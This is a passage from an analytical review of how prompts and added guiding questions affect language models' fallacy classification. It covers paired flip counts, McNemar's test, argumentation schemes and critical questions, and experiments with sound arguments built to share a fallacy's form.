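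*Missci* (2024), a dataset of arguments that misrepresent scientific publications, shows that a single label can omit other fallacies that fit equally well. Its annotators assigned 550 fallacies to 435 pieces of fallacious reasoning because some pieces fitted more than one label. When the researchers allowed only one label per piece, agreement was 0.520.

Inconsistent definitions contribute to the problem. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of comments on news articles, notes that some datasets define "appeal to authority" as citing a false authority, while others define it as citing a genuine one without further evidence. Its experts sometimes disagreed even about whether a fallacy was present. One marked a comment about what democracy means as fallacious, while another considered it a legitimate way of defining the word.

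A rejected label can also be defensible but less apt. Alhindi and colleagues discuss a sentence from PROPAGANDA that calls a woman's sincere beliefs a sign of lunacy and her lawyer "even loonier". The gold label is doubt, meaning an attack on someone's credibility, but their model answered name calling. The expert who checked the errors preferred doubt but did not consider name calling wrong. The switch in the lending example may be similar. A remark that uses a stereotype to attack a person contains both faults, and *ad hominem* is the better label if the remark relies mainly on the attack.

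Newer models also often disagree with human annotators on climate texts. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 107 passages from LOGIC-Climate, a different dataset from CLIMATE. Only about 20 percent of the labels the models proposed matched the human labels. The researchers also had a model translate each explanation into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the reasoning passed the check for over 90 percent of the labels. They think the many labels that passed but did not match suggest plausible readings that the annotators left out.

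That conclusion is too generous to the models. One assumption in the sample proof that Huang and colleagues print is a rule that a vague, unspecific and sweeping claim is a faulty generalization. The check confirms that the label follows from this rule, but not that the rule is sensible or that the passage fits it. The figure of 20 percent is also lower than it would be under ordinary scoring, because models could propose up to three labels for a passage and most passages had only one. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels and 53 matched, but no more than about 58 percent could have. The study still shows that a model can produce a tidy explanation for a label that human annotators did not choose, so any guiding question made from such an explanation calls for caution.

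### A comparison that would separate the causes

The three examples show that guiding questions can correct one answer and change another that matched the gold label. They also show that unrelated topics weren't the only cause of the changes. The examples don't show how common either result is, because Jeong and colleagues selected them as illustrations. They also can't identify the cause, because each guiding question added length, a topic, a particular emphasis and sometimes a cue to a base prompt that had no question.

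To separate these, researchers could keep the model, the text and the list of labels fixed and write questions by hand that differ in one respect at a time. For the sentence about Sam and the bank, the questions might be these:

| Added question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Does this text contain a fallacy? | Adding a question with no useful content |
| Do banks in other countries open on Saturdays? | An unrelated topic |
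| Do some students understand money? | Disputing whether the claim is true |
| Is this view of students a stereotype? | Disputing the claim with a word that suggests a label |
| Does the speaker discuss whether the terms are unfair? | Directing attention to the inference |

The question with no useful content is the most important, since two of the three questions in each failure were supposedly of that kind. If gpt-4 switches from *ad hominem* to faulty generalization about as often with that question as with the others, then its original answers were unstable and there is little need for a theory about topics. If the question about Saturday opening causes more errors than the one with no useful content, unrelated topics have their own effect. A difference between the two questions about students would suggest that the word "stereotype" matters, although the researchers would need to try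 several wordings, because no two questions differ in exactly one way.

Researchers should also run the base prompt repeatedly and record the probability of every label, to identify texts on which the model was close to a tie before any questions were added. To test whether the errors share a source, they could have a model write one set of augmentations with the list of fallacies in view and another without it. If the three questions point to the same wrong label much less often without the list, the writing model's own guess probably influenced all three.

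The gold labels need a separate check. Several annotators could list every label they would accept for each text before seeing any of the model's answers. A switch from one acceptable label to another would then count as a change of answer but not as an error. On the evidence above, the drought example might well be such a switch, while the lending example would more likely still count as an error.

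## Counting the inputs that a prompt helps and harms

Three hand-picked examples can't show how often an added question corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a correct one wrong. To find out, researchers have to run the base prompt and the scaffolded prompt on the same items and compare the answers one by one. Jeong and colleagues publish the accuracy and macro-F1 of each prompt but not this comparison. The accuracies set only wide limits on how many correct answers the questions could have made wrong.

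### Four outcomes for each item

The model's answer for an item can be right or wrong with the base prompt and right or wrong with the scaffold, which gives four outcomes. Each letter stands for the number of items with one of these outcomes.

| | Right with the scaffold | Wrong with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the base prompt | a (still right) | c (harmful flip) |
| Wrong with the base prompt | b (helpful flip) | d (still wrong) |

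If N is the total number of items, accuracy is (a + c) / N with the base prompt and (a + b) / N with the scaffold. Subtracting the first from the second removes a:

change in accuracy = (b − c) / N

The net change in right answers is therefore the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful flips. We can calculate this difference from the two accuracies, but not b or c separately.

A change of label is not a flip if both labels are wrong. For example, if the gold label is *ad hominem* and the classifier changes its answer from red herring to *ad populum*, the item is counted in d.

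### What a rise from 50 to 70 can hide

On ARGOTARIO, gpt-3.5-turbo had an accuracy of 0.50 with the base prompt and 0.70 with the explanation question. On a notional 100 items, that is a rise from 50 right answers to 70. All of these tables fit it:

| Still right (a) | Helpful flips (b) | Harmful flips (c) | Still wrong (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

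In the first row the question did no damage. In the last it spoiled 30 of the 50 answers that were right to begin with. The range stops there because only 50 items were wrong at the start, so there can't be more than 50 helpful flips. In general, if R₀ items are right with the base prompt and R₁ with the scaffold,

max(0, R₀ − R₁) ≤ c ≤ min(R₀, N − R₁)

A prompt can raise accuracy greatly and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. The full method raised gpt-4's accuracy on CLIMATE from 0.18 to 0.78. On 100 items, the formula allows up to 18 harmful flips, which would be every answer gpt-4 originally had right. That many is unlikely, but the accuracies don't rule it out.

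The counterargument question left gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on ARGOTARIO at 0.50. It may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected all 50 wrong answers and introduced errors in the 50 that were right. Macro-F1 also stayed the same, at 0.41, but this is weak evidence that few answers changed, because corrections and new errors that offset each other could also leave it unchanged.

Added text can correct some answers and make about as many others wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated text to yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the model LLaVA changed by 0.0 points while 7.6 percent of its answers changed. Because each question had only two possible answers, every change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so about 3.8 percent of the answers must have changed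 in each direction.

Results for each class would narrow the limits on how many inputs a prompt helps and harms. If a scaffold gives five fewer correct answers on *ad hominem* and twenty more on faulty generalization, it harmed at least five inputs, although the total shows only a gain of fifteen. The per-class results for gpt-3.5-turbo hint at this pattern, since the base prompt outperformed all three guiding questions on slogans.

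### McNemar's test

With item-by-item results, a researcher can also check whether helpful flips outnumber harmful ones by more than chance would explain. The usual method is McNemar's test, which suits two prompts run on the same items. It leaves out a and d and treats each flip as a coin toss that is equally likely to come out helpful or harmful. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

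p = 2 × P(X ≥ the larger of b and c)

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) When there are many flips, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

For the table with 20 helpful flips and no harmful ones, χ² is 400 / 20 = 20, and the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about 0.000002. For the table with 50 helpful and 30 harmful flips, χ² is 400 / 80 = 5, and the exact p-value is 0.033. Both results are significant, so a "significant improvement" of 20 points could come from a scaffold that changed no right answers to wrong ones or from one that changed most of them.

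Two sets of answers can differ on many items even when the p-value is high. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two language models whose scores on a common-sense test differed by one item, although on 241 items one was right and the other wrong. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which examines pipelines that give a problem a second pass, two versions of a pipeline differed by about five percentage points on a set of science questions. Only the first version was right on 22 questions and only the second on 32, which gave a p-value of 0.22. The five-point difference could easily be chance, but the choice of version still determined whether the answers to 54 questions were right.

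Some researchers now routinely apply the test to prompting methods. *ARGORA* (2026) presents a method based on structured argumentation and uses a one-sided version of the test to check whether the method corrects more answers than it spoils. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) compared several ways of prompting models on multiple-choice questions and adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons. This adjustment would also matter for the guiding questions. Testing three questions on five datasets makes fifteen comparisons for each model. At a threshold of 0.05, an average of 0.75 of those comparisons would look significant even if no question had any effect.

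Hanna and Feng also use "flip rate" in a different sense, to mean the share of questions on which a model's choice changes when the options are reordered. Flip rates from different studies may not be comparable.

### Raw augmentations against guiding questions

When a prompt lowers accuracy, it must harm at least as many inputs as the net drop in correct answers. Jeong and colleagues' main results show gains nearly everywhere, but accuracy fell several times in a side experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo. There, the researchers gave the classifier the raw augmentations instead of questions made from them. They made one set of augmentations with the 2023 instructions of Sourati and colleagues, which don't list the possible fallacies, and another with their own 2025 instructions, which do.

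These are the accuracies for the raw augmentations from 2023 and the guiding questions from 2025:

| Added text | PROPAGANDA | ARGOTARIO | LOGIC | COVID-19 | CLIMATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base prompt) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Counterargument, 2023 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Explanation, 2023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Goal, 2023 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
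| Counterargument question, 2025 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Explanation question, 2025 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Goal question, 2025 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The raw counterarguments lowered accuracy on every dataset except PROPAGANDA. On LOGIC, they turned at least four right answers wrong per 100 items. On CLIMATE, they turned at least six wrong per 100 items, about a third of the 18 that were right with the base prompt. These results are firmer evidence of harm than the lending and drought examples, because nobody selected the items to illustrate a failure. Across all three kinds of raw augmentation, accuracy fell in eight of the fifteen comparisons and rose in four.

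With the 2025 guiding questions, accuracy rose in fourteen comparisons and stayed the same in one. These accuracies don't show whether the questions changed any correct answers to incorrect ones.

These sets of prompts differ in the instructions for writing the augmentation and in whether the classifier saw the augmentation itself or a question made from it. The researchers also tested each change alone. For explanations on CLIMATE, accuracy was 0.22 with the raw 2023 text, 0.25 with a question made from it, 0.25 with the raw 2025 text and 0.70 with a question made from that. On ARGOTARIO, the corresponding figures were 0.44, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.70. Each change alone raised accuracy by at most 0.07, but both together raised it by at least 0.26.

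This result is strange because the model that writes the question sees only the text and the augmentation, so most of what the question conveys should already have been in the augmentation. Perhaps the useful point is hard to pick out of a paragraph of commentary, and the question isolates it. That would explain why the raw 2025 explanations helped so little. The 2023 explanations may have had no useful point to isolate. The published figures don't test this account.

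### When one answer is seven percentage points

The raw counterarguments also lowered accuracy on COVID-19 from 0.29 to 0.21, which is probably a difference of one fewer correct answer, although it looks like the largest fall in the table. The earlier estimate of about 14 test items, inferred from the scores, fits these results better than the paper's description of the test sets. According to the paper, the test sets other than LOGIC's contain 20 percent of each dataset, which would be about 31 items for COVID-19. An accuracy of 0.21 is impossible with 31 items, since six right answers give 0.19 and seven give 0.23.

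If that estimate is correct, the base prompt produced four correct answers and the raw counterarguments produced three. The counterargument question produced six, the explanation question eight and the goal question nine. None of these gains over the base prompt could be significant at the 0.05 level under McNemar's test. Even in the best case, where the goal question corrected five wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, the p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625.

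The full method got ten right. A single harmful flip would decide whether its gain counts as significant, because the p-value is 0.031 with six helpful flips and no harmful ones, but 0.070 with seven helpful flips and one harmful one.

CLIMATE has the same problem in a milder form. If its test set is the stated fifth of the data, it holds about 137 items, and the fall from 0.18 to 0.12 is about eight answers. The p-value would be 0.008 with eight harmful flips and no helpful ones, but 0.15 with sixteen harmful and eight helpful. Without the flip counts, nobody can tell whether chance could plausibly explain the fall.

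### Harm as a share of the answers that were right

Ten harmful flips are a serious matter if the base prompt got 20 items right, and a smaller one if it got 200 right. It therefore makes sense to divide harmful flips by the number of answers that a scaffold could have spoiled, and helpful flips by the number it could have corrected:

harm rate = c / (a + c)

help rate = b / (b + d)

The first ARGOTARIO table above has a harm rate of 0 percent and a help rate of 40 percent. The last has a harm rate of 60 percent and a help rate of 100 percent. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, define their "harmful flip rate" in the same way, as the share of a model's correct verdicts that become wrong when they add a misleading note to its prompt. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, also separate helpful changes from harmful ones, and distinguish right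 answers lost to false text from those lost to irrelevant text.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) provides the most useful counts for prompting methods. Mitra and Mahmud had one model revise a prompt over up to three rounds, then compared the original and final prompts on test items not used in the revisions. One task was to decide whether a statement is hearsay under American law. The original instruction for this task was a single sentence, and the final one was a six-step procedure, a kind of scaffold that was the same for every input. The other two tasks below were following precise writing instructions and removing personal details from a request. The rates and p-values are calculated from the published counts for GPT-4.1 Mini.

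| Task | Right before | Right after | Help rate | Harm rate | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 35 of 49 | 36 of 49 | 7 of 14 (50%) | 6 of 35 (17%) | 1.00 |
| Writing instructions | 18 of 42 | 28 of 42 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 0.013 |
| Removing personal details | 17 of 38 | 27 of 38 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0.002 |

The revised prompts corrected about half of the wrong answers on each of the three tasks, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points on hearsay, compared with more than twenty on the others. The hearsay prompt turned a larger share of right answers wrong, and the model had also started with more right answers and fewer wrong ones on that task. On the 25 validation items used to choose between revisions, the hearsay prompt had raised accuracy from 76 to 96 percent, so the researchers didn't see the harm until they tested the prompt on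 new items.

The starting accuracy matters because

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × help rate − A × harm rate

where A is the accuracy with the base prompt. With the hearsay rates, the two terms balance when A is about 0.75. If a stronger model started at 0.85 and had the same rates, the procedure would lower its accuracy by about seven points. A stronger model would probably not have exactly the same rates, since it may hold its right answers more firmly. Still, guiding questions that raised the accuracy of gpt-4 could lower that of a newer model without becoming any worse as questions.

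Reducing the harm rate can also reduce the help rate, because a model that ignores added text more often will ignore good advice as well as bad. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures led to fewer harmful flips but also fewer helpful corrections.

### Flips that occur without a new prompt

Some answers change when researchers run the same prompt twice, so an item can count as a harmful flip by chance. If a model gets an item right half the time, and the scaffold doesn't change that, one run of each prompt has a one-in-four chance of giving a right base answer and a wrong scaffolded answer. The lending example could be such a case, though chance alone is less likely because all three questions led to the same new label.

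To measure this noise, Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 items, and one result changed. In a separate experiment on the same task, ten results changed when they ran an edited prompt. The one result changed in the rerun even though they had set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so this setting doesn't remove the noise completely.

Repeated runs make it easier to separate the effect of a prompt from noise. Brown and colleagues ran every item three times with the misleading note and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected 20 answers to each question under each condition. They compared the share of right answers, so a question that fell from 18 right answers to 4 counted for much more than one that fell from 11 to 9. To estimate how much change noise alone would produce,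 they repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the runs without added text, measured the difference between them, and subtracted the average difference from their results.

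## Whether the prompt addresses the argument's form

Counts of helpful and harmful flips measure how often added text changes an answer, but they don't explain why one question helps a classifier and another misleads it. One possible reason is that many fallacies have the same form as good arguments. Added text that draws attention to an argument's form, but not to whether the argument uses that form well, could lead a model to call a sound argument a fallacy.

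### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Logicians often assess an argument by treating it as an instance of a more general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains. An argumentation scheme is a form of this kind for everyday reasoning. The appeal to expert opinion is a common one:

- E is an expert in field F.
- E says that A, a claim within F, is true.
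- Therefore, A is plausibly true.

The conclusion is plausible but not certain, because experts can be wrong. Each scheme therefore has its own critical questions, which test whether an argument of that form should be accepted. For expert opinion, the questions are whether E is a credible expert, whether E's expertise is in the right field, what E actually said, whether E is honest, whether other experts agree, and whether E has evidence.

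Suppose someone argues that Arctic summer ice is probably shrinking because a climatologist who measures it says so. The argument is sound by everyday standards, since the climatologist is an expert in the right field. If the speaker cites a talk-show host instead, the wording and the conclusion hardly change, but the argument fails the first critical question and becomes the fallacy called appeal to authority, or irrelevant authority in some datasets. The ice is shrinking either way, but the host's word is poor support for the claim.

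In *Why Fallacies Appear to Be Better Arguments Than They Are* (2010), the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton links major fallacies to common forms of argument such as this one. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes his warning that many so-called fallacies are sometimes reasonable arguments. The form alone therefore doesn't determine whether an argument is fallacious.

Unlike the guiding questions of Jeong and colleagues, critical questions come from the argument's scheme and leave the verdict open, so whether the argument holds up depends on the answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses this property to examine the moral reasoning of language models. After a model makes an argument, the researchers ask it the critical questions for the scheme it used and score its replies.

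Language models can also write such questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate useful critical questions about a text. The first prompt named the schemes in the text, gave a template of critical questions for each, and asked for questions that would show whether an argument is "good or fallacious". A second prompt asked the model to select the best three. The competition tested the quality of the questions, so the result doesn't show that adding them to a prompt would improve fallacy classification.

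### Sound arguments in the form of a fallacy

To test whether a program judges how an argument uses its scheme, researchers need sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy. Singh and colleagues found almost none in existing datasets. Two annotators read 183 texts that four datasets label as free of fallacies. Only three were sound arguments that used the scheme of a fallacy under study, while 95 were other kinds of argument and 85 weren't arguments. A program could score well on such material by recognising schemes without judging how they are used.

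Singh and colleagues therefore created the missing arguments and released them under the name Scheme Foils. They started from comments in CoCoLoFa that commit one of eight fallacies. For each comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic, in a similar style and of similar length:

- The matched argument uses the same scheme and reaches the same conclusion, but satisfies the critical question that the original failed. A generalization from one anecdote, for instance, becomes a generalization from an adequate sample.
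- The wrong-scheme argument is also meant to be sound, but uses the scheme of one of the other seven fallacies. The generalization might become an appeal to a real expert.

A DeepSeek model then removed arguments that did not meet the requirements, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments.

The wrong-scheme arguments are a control. A classifier might raise more false alarms on the matched arguments only because a machine wrote them, or because carefully written arguments are harder to judge than stray comments. In that case, it should have no particular tendency to label them as the original fallacy.

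The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa. It raised false alarms on 16.6 percent of CoCoLoFa's valid texts and 58.9 percent of the matched arguments. It gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. Wrong-scheme arguments got the label of the fallacy that goes with the new scheme 85.9 percent of the time, and the original fallacy's label only 0.4 percent of the time. For example, the classifier tended to label a sound appeal to an expert "appeal to authority", whatever fallacy the original comment contained.

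These results would mean little if the matched arguments were fallacious. Three annotators judged 72 of them and found 67 valid. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments they confirmed as valid (56.6 percent) as fallacious, so arguments that really were fallacious explain very little of the false-alarm rate.

The wrong-scheme results are less reliable. Annotators found only 77.5 percent valid in a separate check of 40 such arguments, and the classifier flagged 93.5 percent of the whole set, so some of those flags were correct. The instructions for the two kinds of argument also differed more than the design suggests. For wrong-scheme arguments, Gemini had to avoid the original fallacy's typical language and check that a reader would identify the new type. This probably made the new scheme unusually easy to recognise, and may have raised the 85.9 percent figure and lowered the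 0.4 percent one. The false alarms on matched arguments don't depend on those instructions.

A small check on ordinary comments, which were not written for the experiment, gave a similar result. The researchers searched the datasets and found 13 texts that annotators confirmed as sound arguments using a fallacy's scheme. The classifier flagged seven of these, compared with 21 of 110 arguments built on other schemes. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the classifier labeled it an appeal to majority. Thirteen texts are too few to give a reliable rate.

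The size of the problem also depends on the fallacy and the dataset. The effect was weak for appeal to nature, where the word "natural" may be enough of a cue, and for false dilemma, which fits Walton's theory less well. On ARGOTARIO, matched arguments for irrelevant authority drew false alarms 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for hasty generalization. Singh and colleagues warn against using any of these figures to predict how often a classifier would raise false alarms in everyday use.

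Training on similar pairs can reduce the errors. In the earlier study by Singh, a fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 64 percent of the valid arguments in a set of 300 Reddit examples as fallacious. After training with 703 additional pairs, each containing a valid and a fallacious argument that differed as little as possible, it still flagged 26.7 percent.

### Language models and the yes-or-no prompt

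A fine-tuned classifier might have learned from CoCoLoFa to rely on schemes. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same arguments to three language models that had not been trained for the task: Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. In August 2026, they ran each model with two prompts. One listed the eight fallacies and "none", and the other asked only whether the argument contains a fallacy.

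| Detector | False alarms, CoCoLoFa's valid texts | False alarms, matched arguments | Difference with the list (points) | Difference with yes or no (points) | Extra use of the original label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | not tested | +40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 | +45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 | +31.0 |
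| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 | +25.5 |

The last column compares matched with wrong-scheme arguments, using the prompt with the list. All three language models gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments more often, so they too responded to the scheme. The difference was smaller for Sonnet 5 than for Haiku 4.5 and the fine-tuned classifier. Singh and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens as models become more capable, but only the results for the two Claude models support this. Qwen3.6-27B had the smallest difference, even though Singh and colleagues describe Sonnet 5 as the most capable model in the test.

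The difference in false alarms is much less stable across prompts. With the list, both Claude models flagged more matched arguments than ordinary valid comments, but with the yes-or-no prompt, all three models flagged fewer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the list requires a model to name a type. The model can flag a comment only by choosing one of eight labels, and many ordinary comments fit none of them. With the yes-or-no prompt, it can object for any reason.

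Because the result reverses when the prompt changes, the study doesn't show that Sonnet 5 generally finds matched arguments harder to clear than other valid text. The comparison of labels is more reliable, but nobody can repeat it with the second prompt, because a yes-or-no answer contains no label. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They might have checked the critical questions if they had been allowed to reason first.

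The reversal is evidence that a list of fallacies in a scaffold isn't neutral. Even without a counterargument or explanation, the list directs the model toward particular patterns.

### Prompts that presuppose a fallacy

Jeong and colleagues' instructions presuppose that a fallacy is present, as do many of the resulting guiding questions. In the lending example, the explanation question asks what the flaw in the argument is, without allowing that there may be none.

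The guiding questions printed for the Starbucks sentence differ widely from the critical question for a generalization, which is whether the sample is large and representative enough to support the claim. The explanation question is "How does this text perpetuate harmful gender stereotypes and restrict individual expression?", and the goal question is about the speaker's attitude towards girls. Both concern the sentence's social meaning, not the speaker's evidence. The counterargument question comes closest because it mentions the assumption that all girls like Starbucks. However, it is about how "the counterargument" challenges that assumption, and the final prompt doesn't include the counterargument.

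These questions can still help a classifier choose the expected label, because the word "stereotypes" is a cue for faulty generalization. If every text in the test contains a fallacy, recognising the form is most of the task, and the classifier never has to decide whether an argument uses that form well.

This could go wrong with sound arguments. For example, a model that has to find one of the listed fallacies in the climatologist's statement about Arctic ice would probably choose irrelevant authority, because the statement does rely on an authority. The model might explain that the speaker depends on someone else's word. The guiding question might then be how this dependence weakens the argument, and the classifier would have both a label and an apparent reason for it. A critical question about whether the climatologist is an expert in the field would instead lead the classifier toward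 judging the argument sound.

This consequence is an inference, because Singh and colleagues didn't test guiding questions and Jeong and colleagues didn't test sound arguments matched to fallacies. Their studies make it likely that a scaffold that presupposes a fallacy can cue a model to spot a pattern without checking how the argument uses it, but they don't measure how often that happens. The obvious experiment is to add guiding questions to the matched arguments in Scheme Foils and count how many correct "none" answers change to a fallacy label. Researchers would need to run it with both the original instructions and neutral ones.

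Jeong and colleagues tested whether the content of their guiding questions matters. For 100 texts, they replaced a growing share of the words in the questions with related words from ConceptNet, a database of word associations. Accuracy and macro-F1 fell as the share increased, and they concluded that the method depends on structured reasoning. The result suggests that loosely related text doesn't work as well as the original questions. But replacing words also removes cues such as "stereotype" or "personal attack", so performance would also fall for a classifier that relied only on those cues.

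A second test gave the classifier the same three questions but ranked them at random instead of by confidence. On CLIMATE, gpt-4's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.31. With no ranking in the prompt, it was 0.72. On the other four datasets, the random ranking lowered accuracy by at most 0.07. A ranking contains no information about an argument's form, so its large effect on one dataset is another reason for caution about the CLIMATE results.

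### Earlier prompts with neutral wording

In 2024, *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* had already tested ways of making a model analyse an argument before naming its fallacy. These were multi-round prompts: the model answered one or two preliminary questions, and its answers stayed in the conversation when it chose a label. The researchers tried five procedures:

- The model defined each fallacy in its own words.
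- It analysed whether the text was logically reasonable or potentially fallacious.
- It did the same analysis after a warm-up, such as summarising the text.
- It extracted the premises and conclusion, then judged whether the conclusion followed.
- It reasoned step by step.

The second procedure was worded neutrally so that the prompt wouldn't imply that a fallacy was present. The table compares the procedures with two ordinary single prompts across seven models and seven datasets. A lower average rank is better. The last column gives the share of answers that named a fallacy outside the permitted list or said there was none.

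| Procedure | Average rank for macro-F1 | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral analysis with warm-up | 4.13 | 12.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.33 | 6.0% |
| Neutral analysis | 4.35 | 15.1% |
| Single prompt with definitions | 4.65 | 4.1% |
| Model's own definitions | 4.77 | 2.9% |
| Single prompt with names only | 4.90 | 5.0% |
| Premises and conclusion | 5.84 | 12.5% |

Neutral analysis improved the rank but produced about three times as many failed answers as the prompt with names only. Many of these failures may have occurred because the neutral prompt allows the model to call a text reasonable, which is always wrong on datasets made up entirely of fallacies. If the test included sound arguments, answering "none" more readily could be an advantage, though GPT-4 gave that answer too often on COVID-19, where it called most examples non-fallacious.

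The premises-and-conclusion procedure addresses the argument's form most directly, yet it ranked last. The researchers explain that it led models to check whether the premises entail the conclusion, which doesn't identify the type of fallacy. An *ad hominem* and a hasty generalization both fail that check. The climatologist's argument would also fail it, because an expert's statement makes a claim plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A question about form therefore has to suit the kind of argument, and a test designed for formal proofs is too strict for most everyday reasoning.

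On MAFALDA, a dataset with 23 types of fallacy, the procedure gave the best result for four of the smaller models, though it was the worst choice in some other tests. Qwen2.5 14B reached a macro-F1 of 45.9 with the procedure and 33.0 with its better single prompt.

The best multi-round procedure beat the better single prompt in 41 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of several procedures after seeing the results but had only two single prompts to pick from. Extra rounds mostly helped models that were weak to begin with. Even with the favorable selection, GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by only 1.6 points on average, and by 0.1 on LOGIC. The largest average gain was 7.5 points, for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

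The study also casts doubt on Jeong and colleagues' baseline. With a single prompt, GPT-4 was 58 percent accurate on LOGIC without definitions and 60 percent with them. In Jeong and colleagues' later study, gpt-4 scored 40 percent with the base prompt and 49 percent with ranked guiding questions. The prompts differed, and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed too. But the single prompt without definitions beat the full method by about nine points, so part of the reported gain on LOGIC may reflect a weak base prompt.

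### Patterns taken from labelled examples

Papadopulos and colleagues gave models a description of each fallacy's form, without writing anything about the particular text. They compared the standard logical form from a reference website, which has letters in place of the content, with patterns they extracted from labelled LOGIC examples. Each fallacy has three to six of these patterns, which keep some of the examples' wording as well as their structure. One pattern for irrelevant authority describes using a personal trait or experience as implicit proof of authority on an unrelated subject.

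They also tried fixed examples, with one labelled text for each fallacy, and then the same examples with explanations that a person had written. These are the accuracies on LOGIC, in percent:

| Model | Names only | Logical forms | Extracted patterns | Fixed examples | Fixed examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| gpt-4o | 62.7 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
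| deepseek-r1 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 57.8 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5 | 62.8 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |

The extracted patterns raised every model's accuracy by 5.7 to 10.5 points over the list of names, and all six gains were significant under McNemar's test. Logical forms added at most 4.4 points. They probably repeat textbook information the models already have, while the extracted patterns show what a fallacy looks like in sentences like those in LOGIC.

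The patterns also outperformed templates based on Walton's schemes by an average of 10.7 percent. This isn't strong evidence against using argumentation schemes, because the templates came from only four redesigned schemes and left out many fallacies. Papadopulos and colleagues also point out that schemes and fallacies don't correspond one to one.

Adding explanations to the fixed examples lowered deepseek-r1's accuracy from 58.5 to 45.7 percent, the worst result in the table. This is a net loss of about 38 correct answers on 299 test items, and it leaves the model 17 points below its score with names alone. The other five models changed by less than two points. Papadopulos and colleagues don't explain the drop. Explanations don't always hurt deepseek-r1, since its accuracy rose from 70.4 to 72.7 percent when they accompanied examples chosen for their similarity to the text. Those explanations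 came from a model instead of a person, so similarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

Asking the model to explain its own decision didn't help either. Five of the six models were slightly less accurate when asked for a two-sentence explanation along with the label than when given names alone. The differences were at most 2.3 points, or about seven items.

### When the model writes the form itself

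In one experiment, the model had to extract the form of the argument, match that form to a pattern, and then choose a label. As in Jeong and colleagues' method, the model's own description of the text guided its answer. Five of the six models were less accurate than when they matched the text to a pattern directly. Deepseek-r1 again had the largest drop, from 71.5 to 62.2 percent.

A model's label can depend on how it describes the argument's form. In one example, a teaching assistant proposes a few extra points for students who completed a difficult assignment. The professor replies that giving everyone a perfect score for no reason would stop students from working hard. The gold label is extension fallacy, because the professor attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal. o4-mini's description of the form included this exaggeration, and its label matched the gold label. Three other models'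 descriptions omitted it, and their labels were hasty generalization, false cause and deductive fallacy.

A description that doesn't mention the exaggeration gives the model less reason to choose the right answer. Even an accurate explanation or goal question could fail in the same way if it leaves out the detail that distinguishes one fallacy from another. The example also repeats a problem with cues, because o4-mini practically named the fallacy when it wrote "exaggerated", before the classification step. The description may therefore have recorded the model's judgement more than it improved it.

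### Results on other datasets

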